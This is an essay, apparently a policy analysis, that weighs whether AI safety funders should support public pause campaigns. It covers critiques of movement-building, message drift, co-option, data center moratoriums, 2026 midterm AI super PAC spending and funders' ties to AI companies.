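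Expert work can also do harm, which the comparison with research tends to hide. Some people fear that research on controlling AI will produce discoveries that make AI more powerful. Karnofsky says Anthropic's old scaling policy created enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked dangerous abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments. A mild law can also mislead people. One critic complained that SB 1047, a failed California bill on AI safety, implied that annual safety reports could pretty much solve the problem.

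Not pushing for restraint on AI has its own risk. Carlsmith points out that some people oppose restraint even though they accept that humanity might not survive without it. He says that if restraint does prove necessary, their plan is to die.

A donor has more reason to fear a backlash if there will be a better opportunity later. If dangerous AI is 15 years away, a clumsy campaign now could spoil a good chance of legislation in five years, but if it is two years away, there may be no later chance.

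### A pause may be premature or unworkable

One danger of a partial pause, according to Karnofsky, is that it may come too early, nothing bad happens, and the public stops listening to the campaigners. The AI safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) did not agree on what mistakes the movement had made. Some named advocating an unhelpful pause, and others named its past neglect of policy.

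A pause also delays the benefits of safe AI, which might include protection from other catastrophes. Carlsmith tries to estimate this loss. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% annual risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks a delay would quite easily achieve this in each of the first few years, but perhaps not for decades.

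He is more worried about how an international pause would end. Someone would have to judge whether the next model was safe, which might require seeing a country's most valuable technical secrets. The US would expect any international body with Chinese staff to leak them, so an agreement to stop could be easier to run than one that also allows a restart.

Carlsmith shows that countries would not necessarily gain by cheating on such an agreement, so it could last. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If your rival races, you have a reason to race too. If your rival holds back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which may well be too much risk to accept for the sake of winning. Each country might therefore hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. That trust is hard to build, and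 a government that doesn't believe in the risk will race anyway.

People who call a pause premature assume that clearer evidence will arrive in time to use it. This is doubtful because Karnofsky expects the grey zone he describes to last a long time. If it lasts until AI systems are beyond control, a government that waits for proof will never pause.

### Three kinds of refusal

People can decline to support a pause campaign for quite different reasons, and critics of the funders often treat these as the same.

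Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a pause would do more harm than good. Matthew Barnett thought that an indefinite pause would probably be harmful on balance, and substantially worse than a brief one. Evidence that a pause could be enforced and then lifted might persuade them, but a more professional campaign would not.

Others want a pause but won't campaign for one. Karnofsky in 2023 is the best example, although his footnote shows that he was glad for someone else to try. Anyone who wants a pause and accepts Levin's warning about radical demands would end up in much the same position, whether or not Levin himself wants a pause. Good evidence that campaigns work would matter more to these people than another argument about the dangers of AI.

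A person can also favor public campaigns but not the groups that run them. The staff member who liked awareness-raising but was unsure about PauseAI leaned this way. Some campaigners do too, as the splits between PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI show. A donor with this objection could fund a new group or put conditions on a grant to an existing one.

Neither Muehlhauser nor Carlsmith fits neatly into any of these positions. Muehlhauser encourages public argument and, in these posts, has not ruled out a pause, but he thinks other work has produced most of the progress so far. Carlsmith's main disagreement is with campaigners who would drop technical research.

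In September 2026 Coefficient Giving invited founders to propose ambitious new AI safety projects. Its *Project Tailwind* starts from the premise that the world is not ready for transformative AI. If Coefficient uses the project to fund a new public campaign, that would suggest it had mostly doubted the existing groups rather than public campaigning itself.

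## The case against building a popular movement

Some critics think a mass movement on AI would do harm even if it were well run, and more harm as it grew. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, made this case in September 2025 in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. At the time, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were about to publish a book on superintelligence for general readers, and Leicht thought the push for a movement was serious and well funded.

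He doesn't mind the public caring about AI, but he thinks a movement would put AI safety's two advantages at risk: real public support and credibility with experts.

### A poor fit for a broad coalition

Most people who want governments to regulate AI are not thinking about loss of control. According to Transformer, a 2025 poll put existential risk last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Leicht points out that the case for worrying about loss of control is complicated and that years of publicity haven't turned it into a political platform. An organizer who wants a large movement therefore has to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment or inequality, or who just dislike technology companies.

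The other difficulty is that useful policies keep changing with the technology. Leicht says a movement built around PauseAI's 2024 thresholds, a pause at GPT-4's level or a limit of 10²⁵ operations, would now be demanding something unworkable. He contrasts this with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united a very mixed crowd behind one large demand. He doubts anyone could have moved that crowd on to another issue. One reader replied that much the same coalition had since reassembled under the same leader, who said elites had thwarted Brexit. So populist movements may cope quite well with changing demands. The reader thought this made things worse, because goals that keep expanding don't usually lead to good policy.

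PauseAI's answer is to keep one simple public demand and leave the details to policy groups. This solves part of the problem, since the group can keep calling for a pause even if the threshold changes. It helps less if the most useful policy turns out to be something else, such as whistleblower protection, which Leicht thinks is too small to rally anyone. PauseAI says it would back a better demand if one turned up, but Leicht expects that members of a movement will often treat such a switch as betrayal.

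### Message drift

Message drift is the change in a movement's demands as people with other concerns join it. Leicht thinks AI safety is unusually prone to it because nobody can see whether the movement is winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can show supporters why they are moving from seat belts to car design to speed limits, but there is no such count for the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories may even be defeats, for instance if a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

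He expects easier causes to take over when leaders can't say what to ask for next. His essay names hostility to corporations, bias, the environment and equality. In a 2026 description of his worry, Transformer adds data center moratoriums and child safety laws.

There are early signs of this inside PauseAI. A founding director of its Australian chapter estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. The chapter tries to bring conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction. Someone who joined the London march in February 2026 complained that PauseAI's own speaker hadn't mentioned extinction. This is thin evidence, but a movement this small ought to be easy to keep on message.

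Drift matters in legislatures too. Politicians can satisfy voters who vaguely want AI regulated with a law that does nothing about loss of control.

John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that advocates should seek out people who are worried about their children or about data centers, and that they "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First calls these worries symptoms of a deeper problem, a set of billionaire investors and executives with no guardrails. He says AI safety advocates have been worried about the same problem from another angle.

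*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues the opposite, that advocates should take whatever political positions their aim requires, such as supporting rules on computing power, and keep quiet about everything else. It opens with an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit Earth and then posts about zoning reform between television appearances. People would start to wonder how real the asteroid was. Climate campaigners also had a universal message, but they weighed in on many other causes, which helped their opponents present climate policy as part of a left-wing package.

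That is a good argument against posting about zoning but a weaker one against Sherman, because jobs and data centers are at least AI issues. One reader also thought that keeping away from the left had already done harm, because many people who cared about safety joined AI companies and ended up helping them race. Time on the left, the reader thought, would have made them warier of the profit motive.

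The value of an alliance probably depends on what the ally wants enacted. Safety advocates can build on the demands of parents who want companies to test models before release, but not on those of neighbors who want quieter data center cooling fans, even if there are many of them.

### Whether the founders can steer

Leicht expects a movement's founders to lose control of it, and thinks AI safety's message is poorly suited to keeping members disciplined.

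PauseAI has designed its organization around this problem. National chapters agree to shared values, public positions and a code of conduct, and use the name under a license the central organization can revoke. Local groups pass press inquiries to their national chapter, which forwards important ones to the central organization. The central organization does not yet control all the chapters' websites and social media accounts.

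Even if a license bars a chapter from calling itself PauseAI, the chapter's members can still follow someone else. Licensing also provides little control in the United States, where PauseAI US is a separate organization.

A better reply is that public anger is growing anyway and someone will direct it. By July 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026), local opposition had blocked or delayed dozens of AI building projects worth billions of dollars. If AI safety groups stay away, the public will be led by others, most of whom will care less about extinction. McCoy made a similar point about legislation, telling Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another and that the organized constituencies that turn up will shape the result. If safety advocates aren't among them, the law will leave out their concerns.

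McCoy organizes constituencies for a living, so he has a stake in this argument, and taking part in politics doesn't guarantee a group influence. But his argument only requires that groups that stay out have even less. It largely answers the objection that a movement would bring chaos into AI policy, because that chaos will come with or without one, but it doesn't answer the objection that donors' money could make real public concern look fake.

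### Movements that donors build

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht attributes the result to opposition from the populist right, voiced by Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, which senators believed was genuine. He argues that if AI safety donors had spent the previous year organizing that opposition, the ban's supporters could have traced the phone calls back to them. PauseAI did campaign against the ban, but he thinks its part was too small next to Bannon's for anyone to treat it as important.

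He argues that politicians treat activists as a sample of public opinion. Five thousand activists are not many votes, but many more people may share their views. If a donor recruited them, they are no longer a good sample, and politicians may start to discount even the people who would have called without being recruited. Opponents of AI regulation also have an obvious motive to accuse a donor-funded movement of astroturfing, whether or not the accusation is fair.

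Sherman told Leicht that politicians will do nothing without the public, and that a small group in San Francisco has no right to decide who hears about the risk. Leicht replied that anyone may take part, and that he objects only to strategic efforts to build public engagement. He added that if people already care as much as Sherman thinks, nobody needs to build a movement.

Paying organizers does not make public support fake, because people can care about something without ever telling a politician. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia had seen surveys in which about four fifths of people were concerned about AI's harms, and then met a politician's staff, who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. Somebody has to get concerned people to write letters, and organizers need an income. Trade unions pay organizers too, and their members' opinions are still their own. A donor can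 make the charge of fake support harder to sustain by publishing every grant and paying for training instead of scripts, though a hostile politician may not care about the difference.

Leicht advises AI safety funders to dissociate themselves "very clearly" from movement-building, so that its mistakes don't damage their other grantees. He also wants established organizations and training programs to stay out of it, and policy groups to resist using the attention that books and protests attract. He prefers a mix of narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as workers or artists. His example is Encode, which used its standing as a youth group to win support for laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A group like that has a fixed interest, so others can't easily capture it, and if it makes a mistake, the public won't blame AI safety.

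The last advantage, that voters won't connect a youth group or an artists' group with AI safety, could become a liability. If a donor who fears extinction funded such a group for that reason and the public found out, it would look worse than an open grant to PauseAI. Narrow groups can also win their own issues without drifting, but someone would still have to ask for rules on superintelligence, and under this plan they would have no popular movement supporting them.

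### Co-option

Co-option happens when outsiders capture a movement's political force and use it for something else, whereas message drift happens when the movement's own members change its demands. When PauseAI appealed for money in 2026, one reader passed on an argument about co-option from a private group chat. The argument was that campaigners are gathering a great deal of political will but aren't very skilled at politics. On this view, more skilled people will notice that political will and take it over, and there is no reason to think they will want what the campaigners wanted.

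In the chat's example of how this could go, AI companies set up a sham self-regulatory body and get it a seat on the panel that decides which AI research is legal. The panel then bans everyone else's research and exempts the companies' own in the name of safety. The campaigners get their treaty, but the companies keep building superintelligence. The reader who relayed this argument still supports campaigning for a halt and presented the scenario as something to guard against.

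The historical precedent in the chat was the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulator of American railroads. Congress created it in 1887, after farmers and merchants complained for years about unfair freight rates. It was weak until 1906, when Congress let it set maximum rates. From 1935 it also regulated trucking, and by restricting new firms and controlling prices, it protected the railroads and established truckers from competition. Congress abolished it in 1995. Historians disagree about how early the railroads came to dominate the commission. Some think the railroads welcomed regulation from the start because it could end price wars, while others point to the years before the First World War, when the commission refused rate increases that the railroads badly wanted.

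So a regulator created because of public pressure ended up sheltering the industry. But this took decades, and AI companies may not need that long, since they could write their exemption into the law at the start. Companies captured this regulator, which can also happen to one designed entirely by experts. When another reader made that point about regulation in general, the first reader replied that private negotiation has some natural protection against this that a public movement lacks. This is doubtful, since AI companies' lobbyists are used to working in private meetings.

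PauseAI replies that co-option mostly threatens loosely organized crowds, whereas it trains its members and gives them one demand that is hard to alter unnoticed. Its evidence is an anecdote about a volunteer who proposed ethical investment guidelines that would take account of companies' contributions to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative of another chapter, who had worked on climate campaigns, warned that companies could abuse the guidelines as they had abused green labels. The quick warning is encouraging, but a large and well-paid lobbying effort would be a harder test.

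### A data center moratorium, from a town meeting to Congress

Data centers are a good test of all this because the same demand now exists at every level of American government. The order below runs from local to national rather than by date, and the town in the example acted after the state did.

TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that now builds AI data centers, wants to put a 300-megawatt one near Cayuga Lake in Lansing, New York. Hundreds of people came to a hearing in November 2026. According to the campaigners' press release, readMedia's *Hundreds of FLX Residents Turn Out for Data Center Ban In Lansing* (2026), residents spoke about water, energy costs, noise, surveillance and corporate power. The town board voted 3–2 for a ban the next day, but it may have needed four votes because of a protest by landowners, according to *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026).

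Local opposition to data centers has close to zero effect on existential risk. A developer can build elsewhere. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that met opposition in Memphis and moved its project across the state line. A company could also win over many residents by paying for its own electricity and making less noise, without changing the AI inside the building.

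New York Governor Kathy Hochul said in May 2026 that she wasn't considering an outright moratorium on data centers. In July she ordered one, and then made it a centerpiece of her re-election campaign (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). The order suspends for up to a year state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts. Hochul's reasons were utility bills, water and noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). In early December a stricter state bill was still on its way to her (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*).

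Hochul's order is much bigger than Lansing's ban, but it probably does little more to reduce existential risk. Companies can build in other states, and environment department officials will spend the year drafting rules. Maine shows how local the concern can be. Its governor vetoed a moratorium because the bill didn't exempt one project with strong community support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). The main gain for safety advocates is that an ambitious politician decided the word "moratorium" would win votes.

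In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The findings in the U.S. Senate bill include the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that meet certain conditions. One condition is that the government must approve AI products before release, checking among other things that they don't threaten "the future of humanity". The others concern jobs, sharing the wealth from AI, electricity bills, the environment, local consent, subsidies and union labor. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

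This could lower existential risk, though perhaps not by much. The government would review products before release, so a company could still train a dangerous system and use it internally, which is the false victory Leicht described. In *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, one safety advocate expected that even a full year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only months, because existing data centers would keep running and companies would put their money into research. The advocate wrote before Sanders introduced the bill, and its ban on upgrades might make the delay longer. The advocate also feared that the bill would tie AI safety to weak environmental arguments about water, and thought the best outcome might be for it to make a pause respectable and then fail. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported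 that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

The bill's two sponsors already describe it differently. Sanders announced it as a pause in AI development for the safety of humanity. When Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, she began with immigration agents' use of AI for surveillance and with sexual deepfakes, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Schneier, in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, instead urges organizers to turn fights over data centers into a campaign against concentrated wealth and power, and dismisses talk of superintelligence as hyperbole.

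The example mostly supports Leicht until September 2026, when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed outlawing superintelligence. At least one politician's demands have therefore moved toward addressing existential risk, though town meetings may not have caused this change. According to Transformer, Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at their institute's Berkeley offices that February, a month before he announced the data center bill.

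## The case that binding rules need public pressure

A bill to outlaw superintelligence still has to get past the companies that want to build it. Campaigners don't think expert advice can manage that alone. Their argument has four premises:

1. Binding rules, meaning laws or treaties that developers must obey, would cost developers a great deal, so developers will resist them.
2. Developers can outspend the experts who argue for the rules.
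3. Officials will go against that money only if they expect voters to punish them for doing nothing.
4. Most voters want AI developed cautiously but care more about other issues.

If all four are true, AI safety is short of salience and organization, and more expert advice won't supply either.

### What developers stand to lose

Some rules, such as a requirement to publish a safety plan, take only a few employees' time to follow, but a pause would stop a company from building the product its investors have paid for. Da Rui and Fournes expect resistance to restrictions like a pause to get harder to overcome, because governments are building AI into public services and defense and will become reluctant to restrain their own suppliers.

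Da Rui and Fournes don't assume that every developer will fight regulation. Some company leaders stay in the race because they think it is inevitable and that dropping out alone would make things worse. A rule that bound everyone might suit these leaders well. Others, in da Rui and Fournes's view, are willing to gamble everyone's lives on winning.

The industry did split during the 2026 midterm elections, though over much milder rules than a pause.

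### The money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

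The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, over 13 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he came second.

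Bores said his opponents had wanted to make people afraid to stand up to them. WYSU (2026) reported that the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same state law without attracting the same attacks. Leading the Future spent $8 million on a race that another supporter of AI regulation won. The money may still have been well spent if it deterred other legislators from backing regulation.

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. White (2026) argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that much of the crypto PACs' leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, said he started giving to candidates open to AI regulation because he worried that the same fear would silence politicians on AI (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political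 races*).

The totals don't fit the claim that developers outspend their opponents.

| What was counted | For light regulation | For stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI-focused super PACs, on the federal record by November 6 | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Leading the Future and Public First only, to late October | about $35 million | about $24 million |
| The Bores primary | $8.1 million | about $15 million |

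The first row comes from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). At least one of these counts must be incomplete, since Leading the Future can't have spent more than its whole side. Gage notes one such gap in a Senate race, where federal records showed $3.2 million from Leading the Future's network and press reports put it at $4.8 million. The $44.4 million also includes money from groups funded by tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, who are often more worried about who controls AI than about extinction. Even so, the people asking for stricter rules had plenty of money in 2026, and probably more than the other side.

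The industry could have spent more. According to Curi, Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees revolted, and Leading the Future finished with over $20 million unspent. Some of the money for stricter rules also came from an AI company, Anthropic, which gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending its donations on elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies and individuals who together gave over $180 million to influence the midterms.

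The side asking for stricter rules relied heavily on money from a company those rules would bind. Anthropic has said that having the option to slow or pause AI development would be good for the world. That is not the same as paying for a campaign to stop its own research, and a campaign for a treaty could not count on the money that supported Bores. The claim that developers can outspend their opponents is wrong for the 2026 elections, but it would probably hold in a fight over a pause.

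### Whether voters can outweigh the money

At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Da Rui and Fournes take this as direct evidence that conviction isn't enough, though her request could also have been a polite refusal.

Fournes, who has worked in finance, has a better explanation for why politicians hesitate to speak up early about AI, even when they privately agree with the campaigners. A fund manager who loses money in a year when everyone else does keeps their clients, because nobody could have known, but one who loses money alone on an unusual bet goes out of business. Fournes thinks politicians face the same risk if they speak up alone. When a large group of voters is visibly worried, they are no longer alone.

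On this view, the quality of the letters hardly matters. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Even a clumsy letter shows a legislator that a constituent looked up their representative, made the effort to write, and may remember the reply on election day. Experts can present the arguments in a separate meeting.

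The midterms offer some support for this case. Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, than any other general election candidate. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. By Gage's count, the network also lost both of the other competitive general election races it entered. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and the observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become. In Ohio, the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

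This shows less than it may seem to, because Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. As a rough check, if voters had been choosing mainly on AI, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done well, but most of them lost while its Democrats won. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) gives voters' anger over data centers more credit for the Democratic victories.

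Politicians can react to an issue without proof that it decides elections. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). The day after the results, President Trump's former press secretary, Sean Spicer, published *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*. *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* urges the party to turn Trump's voluntary accord with AI companies into law before 2028. Spicer is recommending a binding rule because of what voters might do, as campaigners predict. But nobody knows how much campaign groups contributed to this, and many of the voters were angry about data centers.

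### Support is not salience

Wiblin, citing an Associated Press report on polling, says large majorities want their governments to prioritize developing AI more carefully, even if that reduces America's lead over China. This is more informative than asking people whether AI should be safe, because mentioning China gives them a reason to say no.

It is harder to establish how much voters care. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters considered AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. AI ranked fourth at best, because higher percentages cited other issues, including government corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*).

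Ranking fourth would still be remarkable for an issue that voters supposedly ignore, but the question tends to overstate AI's importance to them. It combined AI with data centers, so a voter worried about electricity bills counts the same as one worried about extinction. Several issues scored above 56%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. A voter could call AI a major factor and still choose a candidate entirely on grocery prices. The answer also doesn't show which AI policy the voter wanted.

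Voters probably give AI a higher priority now than they did in 2025, but they still seem to rank the loss of control over advanced AI low. It came last among the public's AI concerns in the 2025 poll that Transformer reported. Wiblin thinks a serious effort to stop the race would require AI risk to be the country's first priority, or perhaps its second or third.

An example with invented numbers shows why public support alone may not move a legislator. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a district, the incumbent wins by 12,000, and a poll finds that 70% of the voters, or 210,000, want AI development slowed. The poll doesn't measure how many of them would switch to the challenger over the issue. Each switch cuts the incumbent's lead by two votes. If 1% of them (2,100 people) would switch, the lead shrinks by 4,200 and the incumbent still wins. If 3% (6,300 people) would switch, it shrinks by 12,600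 and the incumbent loses.

The example simplifies by assuming that all the switchers had voted for the incumbent. But it shows that a campaign might matter without changing anyone's opinion of AI, if it finds the small number of people who could be persuaded to vote on the issue and makes sure the incumbent knows they exist. This costs less than persuading a whole country, but it would achieve very little in a district the incumbent wins by 60,000 votes.

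### Four jobs in a movement

Da Rui and Fournes use movement strategist Bill Moyer's framework to explain what a group like PauseAI adds. Moyer thought a movement needs people in four roles at once to last, and that it tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others.

Citizens understand the problem and make concern about it normal. In AI safety, da Rui and Fournes count science communicators and prominent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as Citizens. Reformers work inside institutions, briefing officials and drafting policy, as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute do. Rebels force an issue onto the public agenda through defiance. Change Agents organize ordinary citizens, train them, and build the groups and coalitions that gradually win over a majority.

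PauseAI wants to be the Change Agent. Da Rui and Fournes assign the Rebel role to the groups that draw on general hostility to AI, although PauseAI's protests might make it look like a Rebel too.

They also list five conditions for a pause and divide the work of meeting them along similar lines. PauseAI would help create a visible public mandate, political will in several major powers, and the capacity to exploit a sudden crisis. Policy groups and experts would mostly supply agreement among elites that a pause is responsible, and a ready-to-use technical plan. They want money now mainly to be ready for a crisis. A shocking AI accident might bring in many volunteers, but a group that waits until then to start hiring organizers will probably be too late to take advantage of it.

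Da Rui and Fournes admit that Moyer's framework is a practitioner's rule of thumb, and because they are raising money, they have an interest in finding that their own role is the neglected one. Still, if briefings and organized voters each make the other more useful, as the framework implies, donors shouldn't treat them as competitors, and a field that has spent nearly everything on briefings should get more from its next dollar by spending it on organizing voters. The large funders would also need to believe that the organizers are competent, which is a separate question.

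### Humans in Control's plan for 2028

Humans in Control applies the political-will argument to one decision-maker, the next US president. The president directs federal agencies and international negotiations, so a sympathetic one could do a good deal without a new law. The group wants to question candidates during the primaries because many will still be working out their positions on AI, which will be harder to change by the general election.

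Volunteers also get more attention in a primary than in the general election. A candidate in an early state may spend an evening with a few dozen voters, and would notice if three of them asked about superintelligence. The group expects such questions to work best in competitive primaries, but thinks they will have some influence even in uncompetitive ones.

For now, the group is mostly finding volunteers, forming local teams and giving presentations. It planned a national day of presentations in November 2026. It lists organizing too slowly for 2028 as a risk, so it is also setting up remote programs. Another risk is that people who worry about scams or jobs won't organize around loss of control. In its training, the group tries to connect present harms to that larger danger, but this may not work.

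Timing is the plan's weakest point, as Gates's own warning about how little time there is to act suggests. Humans in Control says it will also support efforts to win safeguards under the current administration, but most of the plan would help only if dangerous systems are still more than two years away.

Humans in Control states that grassroots pressure isn't enough, and that an international agreement would also need policy development, technical work on verification, capable government staff, diplomacy and political leadership. This claim is narrower than the one some campaigners make, and easier to defend. It also means a donor can't judge the plan by whether volunteers alone could produce a treaty.

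### Asking for more than one expects to get

Some supporters of pause campaigns doubt that a pause will happen but think that demanding one makes moderate rules easier to pass. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. Compulsory audits could seem modest next to a ban, and companies could accept them for fear of something worse. Da Rui and Fournes mention radical activists who stretch the Overton window, the range of policies considered respectable, but present PauseAI itself as mainstream.

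Levin warns that radical demands make moderate allies look unreasonable, which is the same mechanism working in the opposite direction. Studies of other protest movements offer evidence on which effect is larger.

The argument that a pause is a usefully extreme demand also fits awkwardly with the polling. If most voters already want AI slowed down, a pause is radical only to officials and the experts they consult. A campaigner can't easily tell a funder that the pause is both popular and extreme, unless the two descriptions are about different audiences.

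The value of public pressure to a donor also depends on what the moderate rule would be. Pressure might produce a concession like Spicer's proposal to write Trump's accord into law. A donor who thinks better audits would greatly reduce the danger should be pleased with that, but one who thinks only a halt would help might see it as a way for politicians to claim they had dealt with AI.

### Rules that passed without a movement

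California and the EU have adopted binding AI rules without a mass movement demanding them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it lets the European Commission fine them or order a model off the European market.

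These laws refute the strongest version of the campaigners' argument, that nothing binding can pass without public pressure. The AI Act is a particularly clear counterexample, because the Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when few voters had thought much about AI. Negotiators added the rules for general-purpose models later.

Campaigners can reply that neither law requires companies to give up much. SB 53 does not require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model, and its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a leading AI company. The AI Act has stronger penalties, but the Commission can't stop a company from training a model in Texas and using it there. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have imposed heavier duties, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. The governor vetoed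 it after much of the industry objected.

The two California bills are consistent with the idea that officials accept light requirements and reject burdensome ones. Two bills can't prove it, though, and the governor gave other reasons for the veto. A funder who mainly wants transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection could reasonably conclude from SB 53 that expert work is enough. But neither bill is strong enough to be a counterexample to the claim that binding rules need public pressure, if the rules in question must let a government stop the most dangerous projects.

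### Whether a treaty needs more support than a law

A US law normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, as Leading the Future pointed out to Curi. A treaty needs two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if everyone votes. The day after the midterms, Hashim thought Democrats might have 56 seats. If they all voted yes, they would need four Republicans for a law and eleven for a treaty. A law that Trump vetoed would also need two thirds of the Senate, as well as two thirds of the House.

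Presidents can also make international agreements without Senate approval, which suits Humans in Control's focus on the White House. A later president could drop such an agreement fairly easily, so it would need continued support after the signing, which is hard to build through private briefings.

Da Rui and Fournes concede that earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, came about without strong public support. (The United Nations' 2005 declaration on cloning isn't binding, though many countries have their own bans.) The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better example, because it is a binding treaty that officials negotiated without a mass movement behind it. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons, partly because it doubted their military value, and no government or company has such doubts about AI. Da Rui and Fournes therefore think an AI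 treaty needs organized public support, even though a cloning ban didn't.

That support would have to exist in more than one country. PauseAI has no organized presence in Asia, and China's leaders don't face competitive elections. Wiblin thinks the US government could get China to agree to a treaty through technical briefings on the danger, concessions on trade in chips, threats to race ahead and, as a last resort, sabotage. If he is right, American voters could matter a great deal to a treaty, but mainly by getting their own government to seek one.

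## Whether funders' interests and backgrounds explain the reluctance

Campaigners who think binding rules need public pressure have to explain why so many well-informed funders won't pay for it. Some point to what the funders own, who their friends are, and what jobs they had before. These facts affect how far others should defer to the funders' judgment, but they can't settle whether public campaigns work, since a person with a conflict of interest may still be right.

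### Money in AI companies

Many AI safety funders also invested in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. So did Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which later became Macroscopic. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory. Of the seven largest funders for 2026, only Longview has no obvious link to an AI company's shares, though some of its wealthy clients may well own them.

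Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and works at the company. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. When he left Open Philanthropy in 2024, he wrote that it would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its grants.

He didn't claim to be impartial. His wife had no immediate plan to sell all her Anthropic shares, which carry voting rights, and he pointed out that selling them would not make him neutral about a company she helps run. She had pledged 80% of the shares to charity, though the pledge wasn't legally binding. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all.

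Friendships with people at AI companies may matter as much as shares in those companies. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff compare the field to one in which environmental activists and oil executives are close friends. They think these ties may make the field's core organizations less able to fund work that AI companies would see as too hostile, but they don't test this. Campos knows the field from inside as the founder of SaferAI, a nonprofit for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended grants.

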